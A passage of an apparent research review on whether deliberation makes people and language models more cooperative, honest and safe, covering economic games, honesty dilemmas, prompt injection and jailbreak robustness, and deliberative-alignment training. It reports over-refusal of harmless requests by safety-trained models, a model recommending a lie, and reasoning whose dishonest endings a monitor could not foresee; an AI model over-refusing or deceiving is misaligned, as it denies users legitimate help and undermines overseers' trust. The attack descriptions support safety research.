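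The average share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%. It couldn't have fallen, because the models kept their valid questions and retried only the rejected ones. Much of the improvement seems to have come from retrying rather than from reflection. Simply trying again worked about as well as two of the three kinds of advice. The third, a written explanation of the failure, did somewhat better on average, but the difference wasn't statistically significant for six of the eight models. The reasoning models gained no more than the others.

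In 85% of the cases where a second attempt failed, it failed in the same way as the first. A few kinds of failure were so common that chance alone would have produced about 75%, so the excess is real but fairly small. The grading was also imperfect, as the model graders agreed only moderately with human ones. No people attempted the task, so the experiment doesn't show that people would have reflected better.

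One session shows how a review can go wrong. OpenAI's o4-mini proposed a well-known riddle about a patch of lily pads that keeps doubling in size, which is one of the three questions in Frederick's original test. The model reasoned that it must not copy an existing item, but it wrongly stated that the riddle wasn't one and used it. After the riddle was rejected, the model reflected on the rejection, defended its choice and used the riddle again.

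The models in this experiment had more help than a model reviewing its own work usually gets, because the graders told them which questions had failed. Weatherhead and colleagues recommend tying reflection to outside checks, such as a program that enforces the rules or a human reviewer. A program that compared each draft with a list of published questions would have caught the lily pad question both times.

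## Does deliberation make people and models more honest or cooperative?

If slow thinking restrains bad impulses, people and models should share more and lie less when they deliberate. Experiments on people give this idea little support. Deliberation hardly changes how much they cooperate, and its effect on honesty seems to depend on whom a lie would harm. The effects on models have been larger but inconsistent. Reasoning made several models less cooperative and several others more honest.

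### Cooperation in people

Psychologists often study cooperation with the public goods game. In one version, four strangers each get $4 and decide how much of it to put into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally among the four. If everyone puts in $4, everyone ends up with $8. If one person keeps the $4 and the other three put theirs in, the one who kept it ends up with $10 and the others with $6 each. Contributors get back only 50 cents for each dollar they put in, so contributing loses them money whatever the others do.

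*Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (Rand, Greene and Nowak, 2012) reported ten studies of cooperation in economic games. People who decided faster gave more. Contributions rose when people were forced to decide quickly and fell when they had to wait and reflect. The researchers proposed that people develop a habit of cooperating because it usually benefits them in daily life, but people who reflect realize that it doesn't pay in an anonymous game played only once.

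This dual-process theory predicts the opposite of what AI developers hope for. De Neys notes that other psychologists have used the same framework to argue that people are intuitively selfish and need to deliberate in order to share. So developers can't use the two-systems theory alone to predict whether deliberation will make behaviour better or worse. They also need an account of what the intuitions favour.

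The original effect also did not appear when other researchers repeated the experiment. *Registered Replication Report* (Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues, 2017) combined results from 21 laboratories and 3,596 people. Half the participants had to decide within 10 seconds, and the other half had to wait at least 10 seconds. Those under time pressure contributed 0.37 percentage points less (95% confidence interval from 2.60 points less to 1.86 points more). In the original experiment, they had contributed 8.6 points more, with a wide margin of error.

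The 2012 paper had reported a larger gap because it left out everyone who broke the time limit. When Bouwmeester and colleagues applied the same exclusion, they found that people under time pressure gave 10.4 points more than those told to wait. But only 34% of people under time pressure met the ten-second deadline, while 92.5% of those told to wait did wait. People who decide fast tend to give more anyway, so leaving out the slow ones can create a gap even if the deadline changes nobody's contribution. Suppose half of all people are fast deciders who give 70% of their money, and half are slow deciders who give 50%, whatever the experimenter tells them. The time-pressure group and the group told to wait would then both average 60%. If the researchers drop the slow deciders from the time-pressure group, its average rises to 70%.

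A defender of the original finding can fairly reply that the replication is a weak test because most people missed its deadline. The deadline raised the share of people who answered within ten seconds from 7.5% to 34%, about 27 points. If it affected only these additional people, the top of the confidence interval would allow an effect of about 7 points on them (1.86 ÷ 0.27). So the replication doesn't rule out a modest effect. Capraro (2019) adds in *The dual-process approach to human sociality* that participants can take as long as they like over the instructions, so they may have begun deliberating before the timer started.

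*Intuition, Deliberation, and Cooperation* (Rand, 2019) combined 91 experiments that used time limits, memory tasks and other methods. Cooperation was 3.1 points higher when the experimenters encouraged intuition. The effect was largest in experiments that told people to rely on emotion, and excluding those experiments reduced the overall effect to 1.6 points. Capraro warns that people given such instructions may be doing what they think an emotional person ought to do. A meta-analysis by Kvarven and colleagues (2020) also excluded those experiments and found an effect of about 1 point, which could have been due to chance.

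The dispute is therefore over whether the effect is very small or nonexistent. Two-response experiments also suggest that deliberation seldom makes generous people selfish. De Neys reports that people whose final choice is selfish usually made the same choice the first time.

### Cooperation in models

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) tested whether AI models follow the pattern that Rand, Greene and Nowak reported. In their public goods game, four players each had 100 points and chose to contribute all or none of them. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly, but in 33% when it had to write 15 steps of reasoning first. In a separate test, asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again cut cooperation by about 58%.

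The prompt described the best strategy as "uncertain" and didn't ask the model to act in its own interest, but GPT-4o sometimes added that aim. In one trial, its list of reasoning steps ended with considering uncertainty and ensuring self-interest.

Li and Shirado then compared four pairs of models in this game and two others. In the dictator game, the model decides how many of its 100 points to give to a partner who has none. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to keep 100 points or give them to the other, who receives double. The table shows each pair's results, first without reasoning and then with it, over 100 trials per game.

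| Models compared | Points given away, dictator game | Cooperated, prisoner's dilemma | Cooperated, public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 50% → 42% | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47% → 30% | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 49% → 28% | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → the same model with extended thinking | 41% → 32% | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

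Every figure fell, but some of the details fit the slogan less well. DeepSeek-V3 almost never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma even without reasoning, so it showed little spontaneous giving that reasoning could reduce. Claude still cooperated in nearly every trial of two games with reasoning on. Of the model pairs, only Claude's compared the same model with reasoning on and off. OpenAI's o1 also differs from GPT-4o in its training, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap between them. The 15-step test on GPT-4o doesn't have this problem, and it produced a very large drop.

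Reasoning had less consistent effects on punishment. In one game, a player took 30 points from another, who lost 50 as a result. The model could then give up 6 points to take 30 from the offender. GPT-4o punished the offender in 98% of trials and o1 in 59%. Gemini's reasoning model also punished less than its non-reasoning counterpart, but the reasoning versions of DeepSeek and Claude punished more.

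When models played together for ten rounds, less cooperative groups earned less. Groups of four GPT-4o models earned an average of 3,932 points, while groups of four o1 models earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by benefiting from their contributions, but its presence could reduce the group's total earnings. GPT-4o also contributed less often as the rounds went on. In groups with two of each model, cooperation fell from 57.5% to below 50%.

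Li and Shirado describe these results as parallel to human behaviour, though they note that psychologists still debate the human finding. The effect may barely exist in people. GPT-4o's cooperation fell by 63 points when it reasoned, about twenty times the 3.1-point difference in Rand's meta-analysis. Anyone who claims that people and models share a mechanism would have to explain why its effect is so much larger in the model.

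A simpler explanation is that a chain of thought lets the model calculate that keeping the points always earns more. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet could presumably do the same calculation, and it still contributed, so what a model does with the result must depend on something else, probably its training. Li and Shirado suggest that training on human preferences teaches models to give. They trace the greed to reasoning techniques that developers partly borrowed from programs that play poker, a game in which one player's gain is another's loss. The link to poker is speculative, and their experiments don't test it.

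Keeping points in these games is also not clearly misbehavior. A purchasing agent that gave half its employer's budget to a stranger would be generous but unsafe. The games measure one kind of good conduct, and the results come from models from 2024 and early 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

### Honesty in people

Psychologists also disagree about whether honesty is intuitive. *Intuitive or deliberative dishonesty* describes two theories: the "Grace" theory, that people are honest by default and need self-control to lie, and the "Will" theory, that they are tempted to lie by default and need self-control to tell the truth. Only the Will theory supports the idea that slowing down makes people more honest.

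The Grace theory has some experimental support. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Capraro (2017) and by Capraro and two co-authors (2019) in which time pressure made people more honest. It also cites a brain study by Greene and Paxton that linked dishonest decisions to more activity in the prefrontal cortex. Bandara and colleagues chose the same region as the model for an AI agent's self-control, but if people also use it to lie, copying its function won't necessarily make an agent more honest.

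Much more evidence points the other way, at least for some lies. *Intuitive Honesty Versus Dishonesty* (Köbis et al., 2019) combined 73 tests involving 12,711 people. It separated lies that harm nobody in particular, such as exaggerating a score to get more money from the experimenter, from lies that harm a specific person, such as tricking another participant out of money.

When the victim was abstract, encouraging intuition made more people lie. On average, it multiplied the odds of lying by about 1.46 (a log odds ratio of 0.38). If 50% of people would lie after deliberating, about 59% would lie on intuition. When the victim was a specific person, encouraging intuition had no significant effect. Köbis and colleagues suggest that people intuitively want both to take the money and to avoid hurting anyone, and that these impulses may cancel out when the victim is a specific person.

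That explanation is plausible but hard to confirm from this evidence, because fewer of the studies involved a specific victim and the results varied a lot. *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research* (Bartoš, 2024) raises broader doubts about the quality of research on dishonesty. Still, the meta-analysis is better evidence than a few experiments from one research group, and it suggests that deliberation can reduce some kinds of cheating.

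An average effect can also hide opposite effects in different people. *Intuition or Deliberation?*, a study of adolescents, argues that honest people tell the truth by habit, and so do well when they decide quickly, while people who habitually put themselves first may become more honest when they deliberate.

Capraro's later meta-analysis, revised in 2023, covers cooperation, honesty and several other kinds of social behaviour. It concludes that intuition favours self-preservation, which fits neither a generous System 1 nor a selfish one. People acting on intuition avoid being harmed, dislike getting less than others, and avoid harming others, especially when doing so might put themselves at risk. This is hard to turn into a prediction about language models, which have no obvious counterpart to a survival instinct shaped by a body.

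### Honesty in models

Yuan and colleagues ran the most detailed test of whether reasoning makes models more honest. They wrote everyday dilemmas in which being honest means losing something, and varied the size of the loss. In one, a manager praises someone for an analysis that a teammate did. The person can accept the praise and say nothing, or correct the manager and lose a raise, which ranges from $1,000 to $100,000 across versions. The researchers also added losses of varying size to an existing set of dilemmas, such as whether a competitive gamer should report a bug that would guarantee victory.

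The researchers asked for each answer in two ways. In the forced condition, the model had to choose option A or B immediately, and they recorded the probability it gave to each letter. In the reasoning condition, the model first wrote 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences, or a response of any length. They tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash and six open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Olmo families, which had 4 to 30 billion parameters.

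The models favoured honesty about 80% of the time even when they had to answer immediately, though less strongly as honesty required giving up more. Reasoning made them more honest, and in the open models longer reasoning generally had a larger effect. In Gemini 3 Flash, the effect was similar at low, medium and high thinking levels. Reasoning changed answers from dishonest to honest more often than the reverse.

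This result supports making models deliberate. Yuan and colleagues contrast it with human behaviour because people become less honest with time to think. They draw the contrast too sharply, because they rely on Capraro's experiments. Köbis and colleagues found that deliberation made people more honest when the victim was abstract and made no clear difference when the victim was a specific person. Models and people may differ here, but the human evidence is too mixed to say so with confidence.

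#### Do the reasons produce the honesty?

If a model becomes honest because it finds good arguments for honesty, a reader should be able to predict its choice from the arguments. Yuan and colleagues tested this with reasoning from Gemma 3 27B. They cut each piece of reasoning just before it revealed the recommendation, which left about 1,000 words, and asked Gemini 3 Flash to guess whether the recommendation was honest. Half were honest and half were dishonest. Gemini guessed right in about 97% of the honest cases but only about 53% of the dishonest ones.

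The reasoning carries more information about the decision than Yuan and colleagues suggest when they call the second figure no better than chance. Given 100 pieces of reasoning that led to dishonest recommendations and 100 that led to honest ones, Gemini would have predicted dishonesty for 53 of the first group and only 3 of the second. Its predictions of dishonesty would therefore have been right about 95% of the time (53 of 56), and its overall accuracy would have been 75%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. But nearly half the dishonest recommendations followed reasoning that seemed to be leading to an honest one, which is a problem for anyone monitoring a model.

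A looser version of the test, which kept the first 1,000 words even if they gave away the decision, had similar results. Across three models, Gemini predicted 93% to 99% of the honest endings and 70% to 81% of the dishonest ones.

The decision can come as a surprise, as in a scenario where a babysitter has secretly fed a chicken sandwich to the child of strict vegetarians and the parents ask who ate it. Gemma listed advantages and drawbacks of having the babysitter blame the child and of having the babysitter claim to have eaten the sandwich. It called the second option a direct lie that damages integrity, but still recommended it, mainly to protect the child from punishment.

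The labels are also questionable. In the babysitter case, the option labeled honest is to tell the parents that the child ate the sandwich, which leaves out who provided it. In another dilemma, a pregnant woman must decide whether to conceal her pregnancy from a community that might shun her, and the researchers count concealment as deception. A model that recommends more honesty in such cases isn't necessarily giving better advice.

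#### Are dishonest answers less stable?

Yuan and colleagues propose that reasoning makes models more honest partly because dishonest answers are easier to change than honest ones. On this account, a model that starts out dishonest may become honest as it writes, even without finding a decisive argument, while a model that starts out honest tends to stay honest. They disturbed the models by rewording the dilemma, generating a new chain of thought, or adding random noise to the network's internal activity as it reasoned. Each disturbance changed dishonest answers to honest ones more often than the reverse.

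Part of this difference should be expected simply because honest answers are more common, even if dishonesty is not inherently unstable. If a model picked its answers at random and had an 80% chance of being honest each time, a second try would overturn 80% of its dishonest answers and only 20% of its honest ones.

Two other tests address this better. In one, the researchers stopped the model after every sentence of its reasoning and made it give an answer. They looked at cases where reasoning had changed the original answer, with equal numbers changing in each direction. The model stayed honest for longer stretches than it stayed dishonest, even in reasoning that ended in a dishonest recommendation. In the other test, they blended the network's internal states from two pieces of reasoning that had led to the same answer, and checked whether the answer stayed the same at every point in between.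 In Gemma 3 12B, it did in all 192 blends of honest pairs but in only 84% of blends of dishonest pairs. In Olmo 3 7B, the figures were 100% and 50%. But the smallest Gemma model and the smaller Qwen model showed no difference until the researchers added noise, so the pattern may not hold for models in general.

Other results fit the idea that arguments explain only part of the effect. Telling a model to reason was often enough to make its answer honest before it had written any reasoning. Reasoning also changed different models' answers on different dilemmas. Among the dilemmas where reasoning switched at least one of two models to an honest answer, it switched both in only about 17% on average. If the dilemmas contained persuasive arguments that merely took time to find, the overlap should have been larger.

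The models tended to choose whichever option came last, and reasoning weakened this tendency, which may explain some of the improvement. Reasoning raised honesty most when the dishonest option was last. It usually still helped when the honest option was last, so the tendency can't account for the whole effect.

All of these results concern recommendations. A model that advises someone to give up a $50,000 raise loses nothing itself, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't measure what a model would do under pressure. An agent deciding whether to report that it broke a test is in a different situation, even if it would give excellent advice to a person in the same position.

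#### Longer reasoning in models told to lie

People usually take longer to lie than to tell the truth, perhaps because a liar has to keep the truth in mind while holding it back. Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*, looked for a similar effect in models. They gave three reasoning models 210 multiple-choice questions and told them to play a truth-teller, a liar, or someone who doesn't care what is true. All three models wrote more reasoning as liars than as truth-tellers.

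This seems to match the pattern in people, but another result undermines the explanation. Morales and colleagues expected models to need the least reasoning when playing someone indifferent to the truth, since that role requires neither working out the right answer nor suppressing it. Instead, the models wrote more in that role than as truth-tellers. They may have needed the extra text to work out how to play an unusual part.

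The result also does not conflict with Yuan and colleagues' finding that reasoning promotes honesty. A model told to lie may need more text to do so, while a model free to choose may become more honest as it writes. But a developer who saw only that lies came with longer reasoning might wrongly conclude that shortening the reasoning would prevent them.

The contrast with Li and Shirado's games is harder to explain. In both sets of experiments, models had to give something up to behave well, but reasoning made them less cooperative in the games and more honest in the other experiments. The difference could come from the models or from the tasks. A model may treat a game described entirely in points as a maths problem with a selfish solution, whereas a story about a cheated teammate may lead it to draw on what people think about honesty. Nobody has run both tests on the same models in a way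 that would separate these explanations, but either would mean that the effect of deliberation depends on what the model has already learned and applies to the task.

### Moral dilemmas

Joshua Greene's account of moral judgment is probably the best-known attempt to divide ethics between two systems. It concerns cases where following a rule conflicts with bringing about the best result, such as whether to kill one person to save five. According to Greene, people intuitively recoil from killing and must deliberate to override this reaction and count the lives. Philosophers call the answer based on results utilitarian and the answer based on the rule deontological.

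According to De Neys's review, people who gave utilitarian answers in early studies tended to take longer and to score higher on tests of cognitive ability, and people gave such answers less often when they had to memorise something at the same time. Later studies often found smaller effects or none. In two-response experiments, Bago and De Neys found that people who ended with the utilitarian answer had usually given it the first time, under a deadline and with their memory occupied. Deliberation only occasionally changed people's minds toward the utilitarian answer, as Greene predicted it would.

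People who refuse to sacrifice one person to save several also seem to register intuitively how many lives are at stake. They take longer to decide and feel less sure than in a case without a conflict, such as killing five people to save one. So intuition can apparently produce both the rule against killing and the comparison of lives saved and lost.

Experimenters can easily mistake weaker intuition for stronger deliberation. Capraro's review describes studies in which people who read moral dilemmas in a foreign language gave emotional answers less often. But using a foreign language doesn't improve scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, so it may dull people's emotional reactions without making them think harder.

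Even if Greene were right, his theory wouldn't show that deliberation makes conduct safer. People disagree about whether the utilitarian answer is better. An AI agent that decided to break a rule against harming people because it calculated that the benefits outweighed the harm would be doing what Greene associates with System 2, and many safety researchers fear that kind of agent.

### Reasoning that defends a conclusion

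Some psychologists doubt that people usually reason to correct their intuitions. Jonathan Haidt argued in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001) that people typically reach moral judgments by intuition and then look for reasons to support them. His evidence included people who condemned a harmless but disgusting act, gave up each of their reasons when an interviewer challenged it, and still condemned the act. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber went further in *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), arguing that people evolved to reason so they could persuade others and judge others' arguments. This would explain why people reasoning alone mostly find support for what they already believe, and why groups whose members argue with one another often do better.

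If people reason to defend what they already favour, giving them more time to think may produce a better defence of a bad decision. Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested a political version of this idea in *Lazy, Not Biased* (2019), a study of fake news. If the idea is right, good reasoners should be especially prone to believe false headlines that flatter their own side. Instead, people who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test were better at telling false headlines from true ones, including headlines that suited their politics. That was only a correlation, but in a later two-response experiment with Bence Bago, Pennycook and Rand found that people believed fewer false headlines after deliberating, whichever side the headlines favoured.

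These findings count against the view that deliberation mainly serves to defend a side. But they don't refute Haidt, because judging a headline differs from making a moral judgment. A reader can check a headline against what they know about the world and notice if it's implausible. Someone deciding whether an act is wrong, or whether a rule applies to their own case, has much less to check the conclusion against.

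The models Yuan and colleagues studied usually settled on an answer long before they finished writing, as Haidt's theory would predict for people. But Gemma's reasoning tended to list the advantages and drawbacks of both options rather than argue for one.

The table compares these results with the predictions of dual-process arguments. The prediction for cooperation and honesty comes from the claim that slow thinking corrects bad conduct, and the prediction for moral dilemmas comes from Greene.

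| Behaviour | Predicted effect of deliberation | Observed effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in people | More | None, or slightly less |
| Cooperation in models | More | Less, with a sharp fall in some models and a slight one in others |
| Honesty in people | More | More when the victim is abstract; no clear effect when the victim is a specific person |
| Honesty in models | More | More, in recommendations |
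| Utilitarian answers in people | More, and rare without deliberation | Slightly more at most, and common without deliberation |

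## Does extra deliberation reduce unsafe behaviour in models?

Extra deliberation has made models safer in some experiments, changed little in others and made them less safe in a few. Simply telling a model to think first has the weakest record. Longer thinking helps models ignore instructions an outsider has planted in a document and notice unstated harmful aims. Training models to reason over written safety rules has produced some of the largest improvements, but several models trained this way also refuse many more harmless requests.

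### Telling a model to think first

Shaikh, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On Second Thought, Let's Not Think Step by Step!*, put 200 openly harmful questions to three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, first plainly and then with "Let's think step by step" at the start of the model's answer. Earlier researchers had used this phrase to improve models' arithmetic. The newest version, text-davinci-003, discouraged the harmful behaviour in 78% of its plain answers but in only 25% of its step-by-step answers. The two older versions discouraged it in only 19% of their plain answers, so they had little safe behaviour to lose. The phrase removed most of the improvement that better training had given the newest version.

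In a sample of harmful step-by-step answers from text-davinci-002, only 13% expressed any hesitation, and most of those still went on to give the harmful advice. The step-by-step phrase may have led to harmful answers because it came at the start of the answer, and a model that has begun listing steps has already started to help.

Shaikh and colleagues also tested stereotypes, using questions that couldn't be answered from the information given. One question was whether it was more accurate to say that a helpful elderly clerk or a helpful teenage clerk had found an item quickly. The model's direct answer was that it couldn't tell. After step-by-step reasoning, it chose the elderly clerk, on the grounds that this sentence was more specific. But when the researchers instructed text-davinci-003 to treat groups equally and to choose "unknown" if it lacked information, it gave the unbiased answer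 at least 95% of the time, even after step-by-step reasoning. With the same instruction, text-davinci-002 still scored about 12 points lower when it reasoned than when it answered directly.

Such a collapse may be limited to that generation of models, but the phrase doesn't reliably make later ones safer either. It changed the safety of Wang and colleagues' three small models in different directions. *Refuse without Refusal* tested the phrase on safety-trained models from four families. With it, they still complied with few harmful requests, and their refusals of harmless ones changed only slightly, in no consistent direction. The content of their safety training mattered more. Models trained on explanations of why a request is dangerous, without an explicit statement of refusal, answered far more of the harmless questions that sound dangerous.

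A built-in thinking mode can also make a model less safe. Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025), in *Beyond SFT*, compared Qwen3-8B with thinking on and off, using a second model to score the safety of its responses from 0 to 1. On questions about deception, Qwen3-8B scored 0.90 with thinking off and 0.71 with it on.

### Giving a model longer to think

The best-known evidence in favour of longer thinking comes from OpenAI. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied how much two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, thought while attackers tried to make them misbehave. The researchers didn't train the models against these attacks or warn them to expect any.

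Longer thinking worked best when the right behaviour was unambiguous. In one test, the model had to answer a question from a web page to which the researchers had added instructions to output the word "COMPROMISED", a kind of attack called prompt injection. In most settings, enough thinking reduced the attack's success rate to zero. Arithmetic problems with misleading text showed much the same pattern, except that when the attacker wanted seven times the correct answer, a little extra thinking at first made the attack more successful. This was apparently because a model that barely thinks can't follow the attacker's instruction properly either.

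The results for harmful requests were mixed. The models became steadily more robust to 35 known tricks for extracting harmful answers as they thought longer. But longer thinking made little difference against an automated attacker that could revise its requests after each failure, and the attacker usually succeeded within a few attempts. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the scoring. They say some revised requests no longer clearly broke OpenAI's rules, so the model could reasonably answer them, but the grader still counted the answers as failures. They may well be right, but then this test can't show that longer thinking protects a model against a persistent attacker.

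They also had 40 people attack o1-preview at five levels of thinking, without telling them which level they faced. The testers kept going until they had 20 successful attacks at each level, and the researchers then tried those attacks at the other levels.

| Level of thinking | Attacks from other levels that also worked | Average attempts per successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 36% | 11.0 |
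| Second | 30% | 16.8 |
| Third | 21% | 15.6 |
| Fourth | 20% | 15.9 |
| Highest | 19% | 22.6 |

Each average is based on only 20 successes, so the differences among the middle levels could easily be chance, but the gap between the lowest and highest levels is more convincing. Needing twice as many attempts is a real obstacle for a casual attacker but a minor one for someone with a few hours to spend.

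In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea on 12 smaller open models. They controlled the length of the reasoning by cutting it off at a fixed number of tokens, or adding the word "Wait" if the model stopped early. As the budget rose from 100 tokens to 16,000, the share of planted instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to about 75%, and its success rate at keeping a secret in its instructions rose from about 60% to about 80%. But longer reasoning barely changed how models handled openly harmful requests. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% of them at every budget.

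Wu and colleagues explain the gains by pointing to the prompts, which told the models explicitly what to do, for example to follow no other instructions in the data. Longer thinking helped the models apply a rule the prompt had already given them. Zaremba and colleagues similarly claim only that longer thinking helps a model apply rules. They say safe behaviour under attack requires that the model can tell instructions from data, that suitable rules exist, and that the model knows these rules and can apply them to unfamiliar cases.

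#### What if the reasoning counts too?

Zaremba and colleagues judged the models by their final output. When Wu and colleagues judged the reasoning instead, longer thinking looked harmful. In tests with planted instructions, one model's score fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning budget grew, because its reasoning was increasingly likely to contain something from the attacker's instruction.

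Much of this fall comes from the length of the chains. If each token has a small chance *p* of containing unsafe material, the chance that a chain of *L* tokens contains some is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*. With *p* at 1 in 10,000, that is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. So the falling score doesn't show that the model's judgement got worse. A chain may even contain unsafe material because the model repeated a planted instruction in order to reject it.

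Wu and colleagues agree that this matters little if the attacker cares only about the final output. It matters more if someone can read the reasoning and find a password or dangerous details there, or if the model can act before it has finished thinking. In a test with simulated tools, Phi-4-reasoning avoided every unsafe action with 100 tokens of thinking, but only about 87% with 8,000. Attackers can also exploit the reasoning process to make a model less safe.

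More effort doesn't shift newer models' choices in one consistent direction either. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used 285 dilemmas to test whether eight models, at different effort settings, would prioritise protecting a particular subject over comparing the physical consequences. Several models did this less at higher effort, but no single pattern held for all eight.

### Harmful aims that a model has to infer

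The case for longer thinking is stronger when the harm isn't obvious. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models the same harmful requests in two forms, one that stated the aim and one that left the model to infer it from scattered information. When the aim was stated, the models responded safely 100% of the time on average, or 95% when the request was buried in 64,000 tokens of unrelated text. When they had to infer the aim, the averages were 55% without the unrelated text and 42% with it.

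Comprehension wasn't the models' main problem. When OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b had to infer harmless aims in the same way, it got 95% to 100% of them right. It could evidently infer the aims, but it often failed to object when they were harmful.

Fu and colleagues then varied the thinking effort of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b. The table shows the share of safe responses when the model had to infer the aim.

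| Thinking effort | No unrelated text | 64,000 tokens of unrelated text | Reported overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 72% | 12% | 27.0% |
| Medium | 91% | 40% | 64.6% |
| High | 92% | 63% | 80.4% |

The overall figure for low effort doesn't match the figures for each length. The only other length tested was 16,000 tokens, and even if the model had never responded safely at that length, the average of the three would be 28%. The figures for each length are a better guide, and they show a large benefit from thinking, especially in long documents. Even at high effort, though, the model served the harmful aim in 37% of the longest cases.

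The smaller gpt-oss-20b improved too. With 16,000 tokens of unrelated text, its share of safe responses rose from 7% at low effort to 60% at medium and 76% at high. Its most common failure at low effort was not identifying the aim as harmful, which fell from 73% of all responses to 13% at high effort. In another 10% of responses at high effort, it gave a warning but then complied.

These results fit the earlier argument that a chain of thought should help most when a decision depends on several steps. In gpt-oss-120b, effort also made more difference when the aim took more inference to work out. Still, Fu and colleagues count a response as unsafe only if it fully serves the harmful aim, so partial help and muddled answers count as safe. They also don't compare over-refusal between effort levels, so some of the improvement could come from the model simply becoming warier of odd documents.

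### Training a model to reason over rules

More thinking can't help a model follow a rule that it doesn't know. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach the rules and the reasoning together:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. For each practice request, it puts the relevant safety rules into the prompt and has a model write a chain of thought and an answer. Another model, which can see the rules, filters out poor examples.
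3. It deletes the rules from the prompts and trains the model on the remaining requests, chains of thought and answers. Since the reasoning refers to the rules, the model has to learn them to reproduce it.
4. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which a model that can see the rules scores new answers, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

After training on many worked examples, the model can apply the rules without having the text in front of it. In OpenAI's example, a user disguises a request for advice on payment methods that would keep the police from tracing a website. In its chain of thought, the model identifies the request, recalls that it mustn't help people break the law, recognises the attempted trick and decides to refuse.

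OpenAI compared its first reasoning model, o1, with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all leading models in 2024. The o1 model was better at resisting attempts to extract harmful answers and refused fewer harmless requests on XSTest, so the improvement didn't come simply from refusing more of everything.

OpenAI says ordinary safety training falls short because models have had to respond instantly and guess the rules from examples. Only the first reason resembles the argument about fast and slow thinking. Deliberative alignment changes both conditions at once, so o1's results can't show how much the extra thinking contributed. o1 also differed from its rivals in many other ways.

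#### The cost in harmless requests

Other groups' versions of this training have often made models much more cautious. Fu and colleagues tested two safety-trained versions of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model. STAR-1 trains the model on reasoning over written rules, while SafePath trains it to begin its reasoning with a short reminder to think about safety.

| Version | Safe when the aim was explicit | Safe when the model had to infer it | Over-refusal rate on XSTest |
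|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72% | 34% | 1.6% |
| With SafePath | 100% | 82% | 41.2% |
| With STAR-1 | 100% | 55% | 36.4% |

Both versions are clearly safer, but they refuse more than a third of the harmless questions. Given 100 explicit harmful requests and 100 XSTest questions, the original model would make about 30 mistakes, the STAR-1 version 36 and the SafePath version 41. XSTest questions are written to sound dangerous, so these models would probably refuse a smaller share of everyday requests.

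Models can also over-refuse everyday requests, though. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) tested models on 500 ordinary instructions. The training method R2D made models refuse most harmful requests, but often made them refuse many harmless ones too. Another method, SafeChain, reduced refusals of harmless requests but gave little protection against harmful ones. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) likewise concludes that many existing defences mostly make models more likely to refuse.

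Reasoning doesn't necessarily cause the extra refusals. *ThinkSafe* (2026) includes a method that trains a model to write one fixed thought and refuse immediately, without real deliberation. A very small model trained this way refused 83.6% of the harmless XSTest questions. *ThinkSafe* instead trains each model on safety reasoning it generates itself. This lowered Qwen3-1.7B's harmful compliance rate to 22.5%, compared with 46.6% for SafePath.

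The effect also depends on the model. Jia and colleagues found that STAR-1 raised the average safety score of a model derived from DeepSeek by 0.39, but that of IBM's Granite by just 0.02. Granite started out safer but ended up less safe than the DeepSeek-derived model. They suspect that STAR-1 works better on models derived from DeepSeek because a DeepSeek model wrote its example reasoning. They got more consistent gains across models from reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own output. OpenAI's method includes a stage of reinforcement learning, which may partly explain its better results.

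#### What the training leaves behind

Even a model that has learned to reason about safety may keep some of its old behaviour. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, "teacher" models of various sizes wrote out reasoning about safety rules, and six small "student" models learned from it. Safer teachers didn't always produce safer students. One student with 14 billion parameters also lost about half of its performance on general tests after learning from a poor teacher with 1.5 billion.

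The student models were also inconsistent. When the researchers sampled eight responses to each harmful request, many requests that had first received an unsafe answer got a safe one more than half the time. Judging by the student's token probabilities and internal activity, the unsafe responses also resembled what it would have produced before its safety training. The training seems to have added a new way of responding without fully removing the old one.

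The researchers used this by generating eight responses and keeping the one that least resembled the untrained student. On average, this cut the harmful compliance rate by 28% to 35% on three tests, while picking a response at random made almost no difference. Picking the response in which the model was most confident raised the rate by 46% to 87%, so confidence was a poor guide to safety.

The selection method takes eight times as many responses and lowered performance on two general tests by 8% and 11%. The resemblance makes the unsafe answers easier to spot but doesn't prove that they came from the old model. These small student models copied other models' reasoning, whereas OpenAI can have a model learn from its own reasoning, so the students may have kept more of their old behaviour.

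### Training agents not to act covertly

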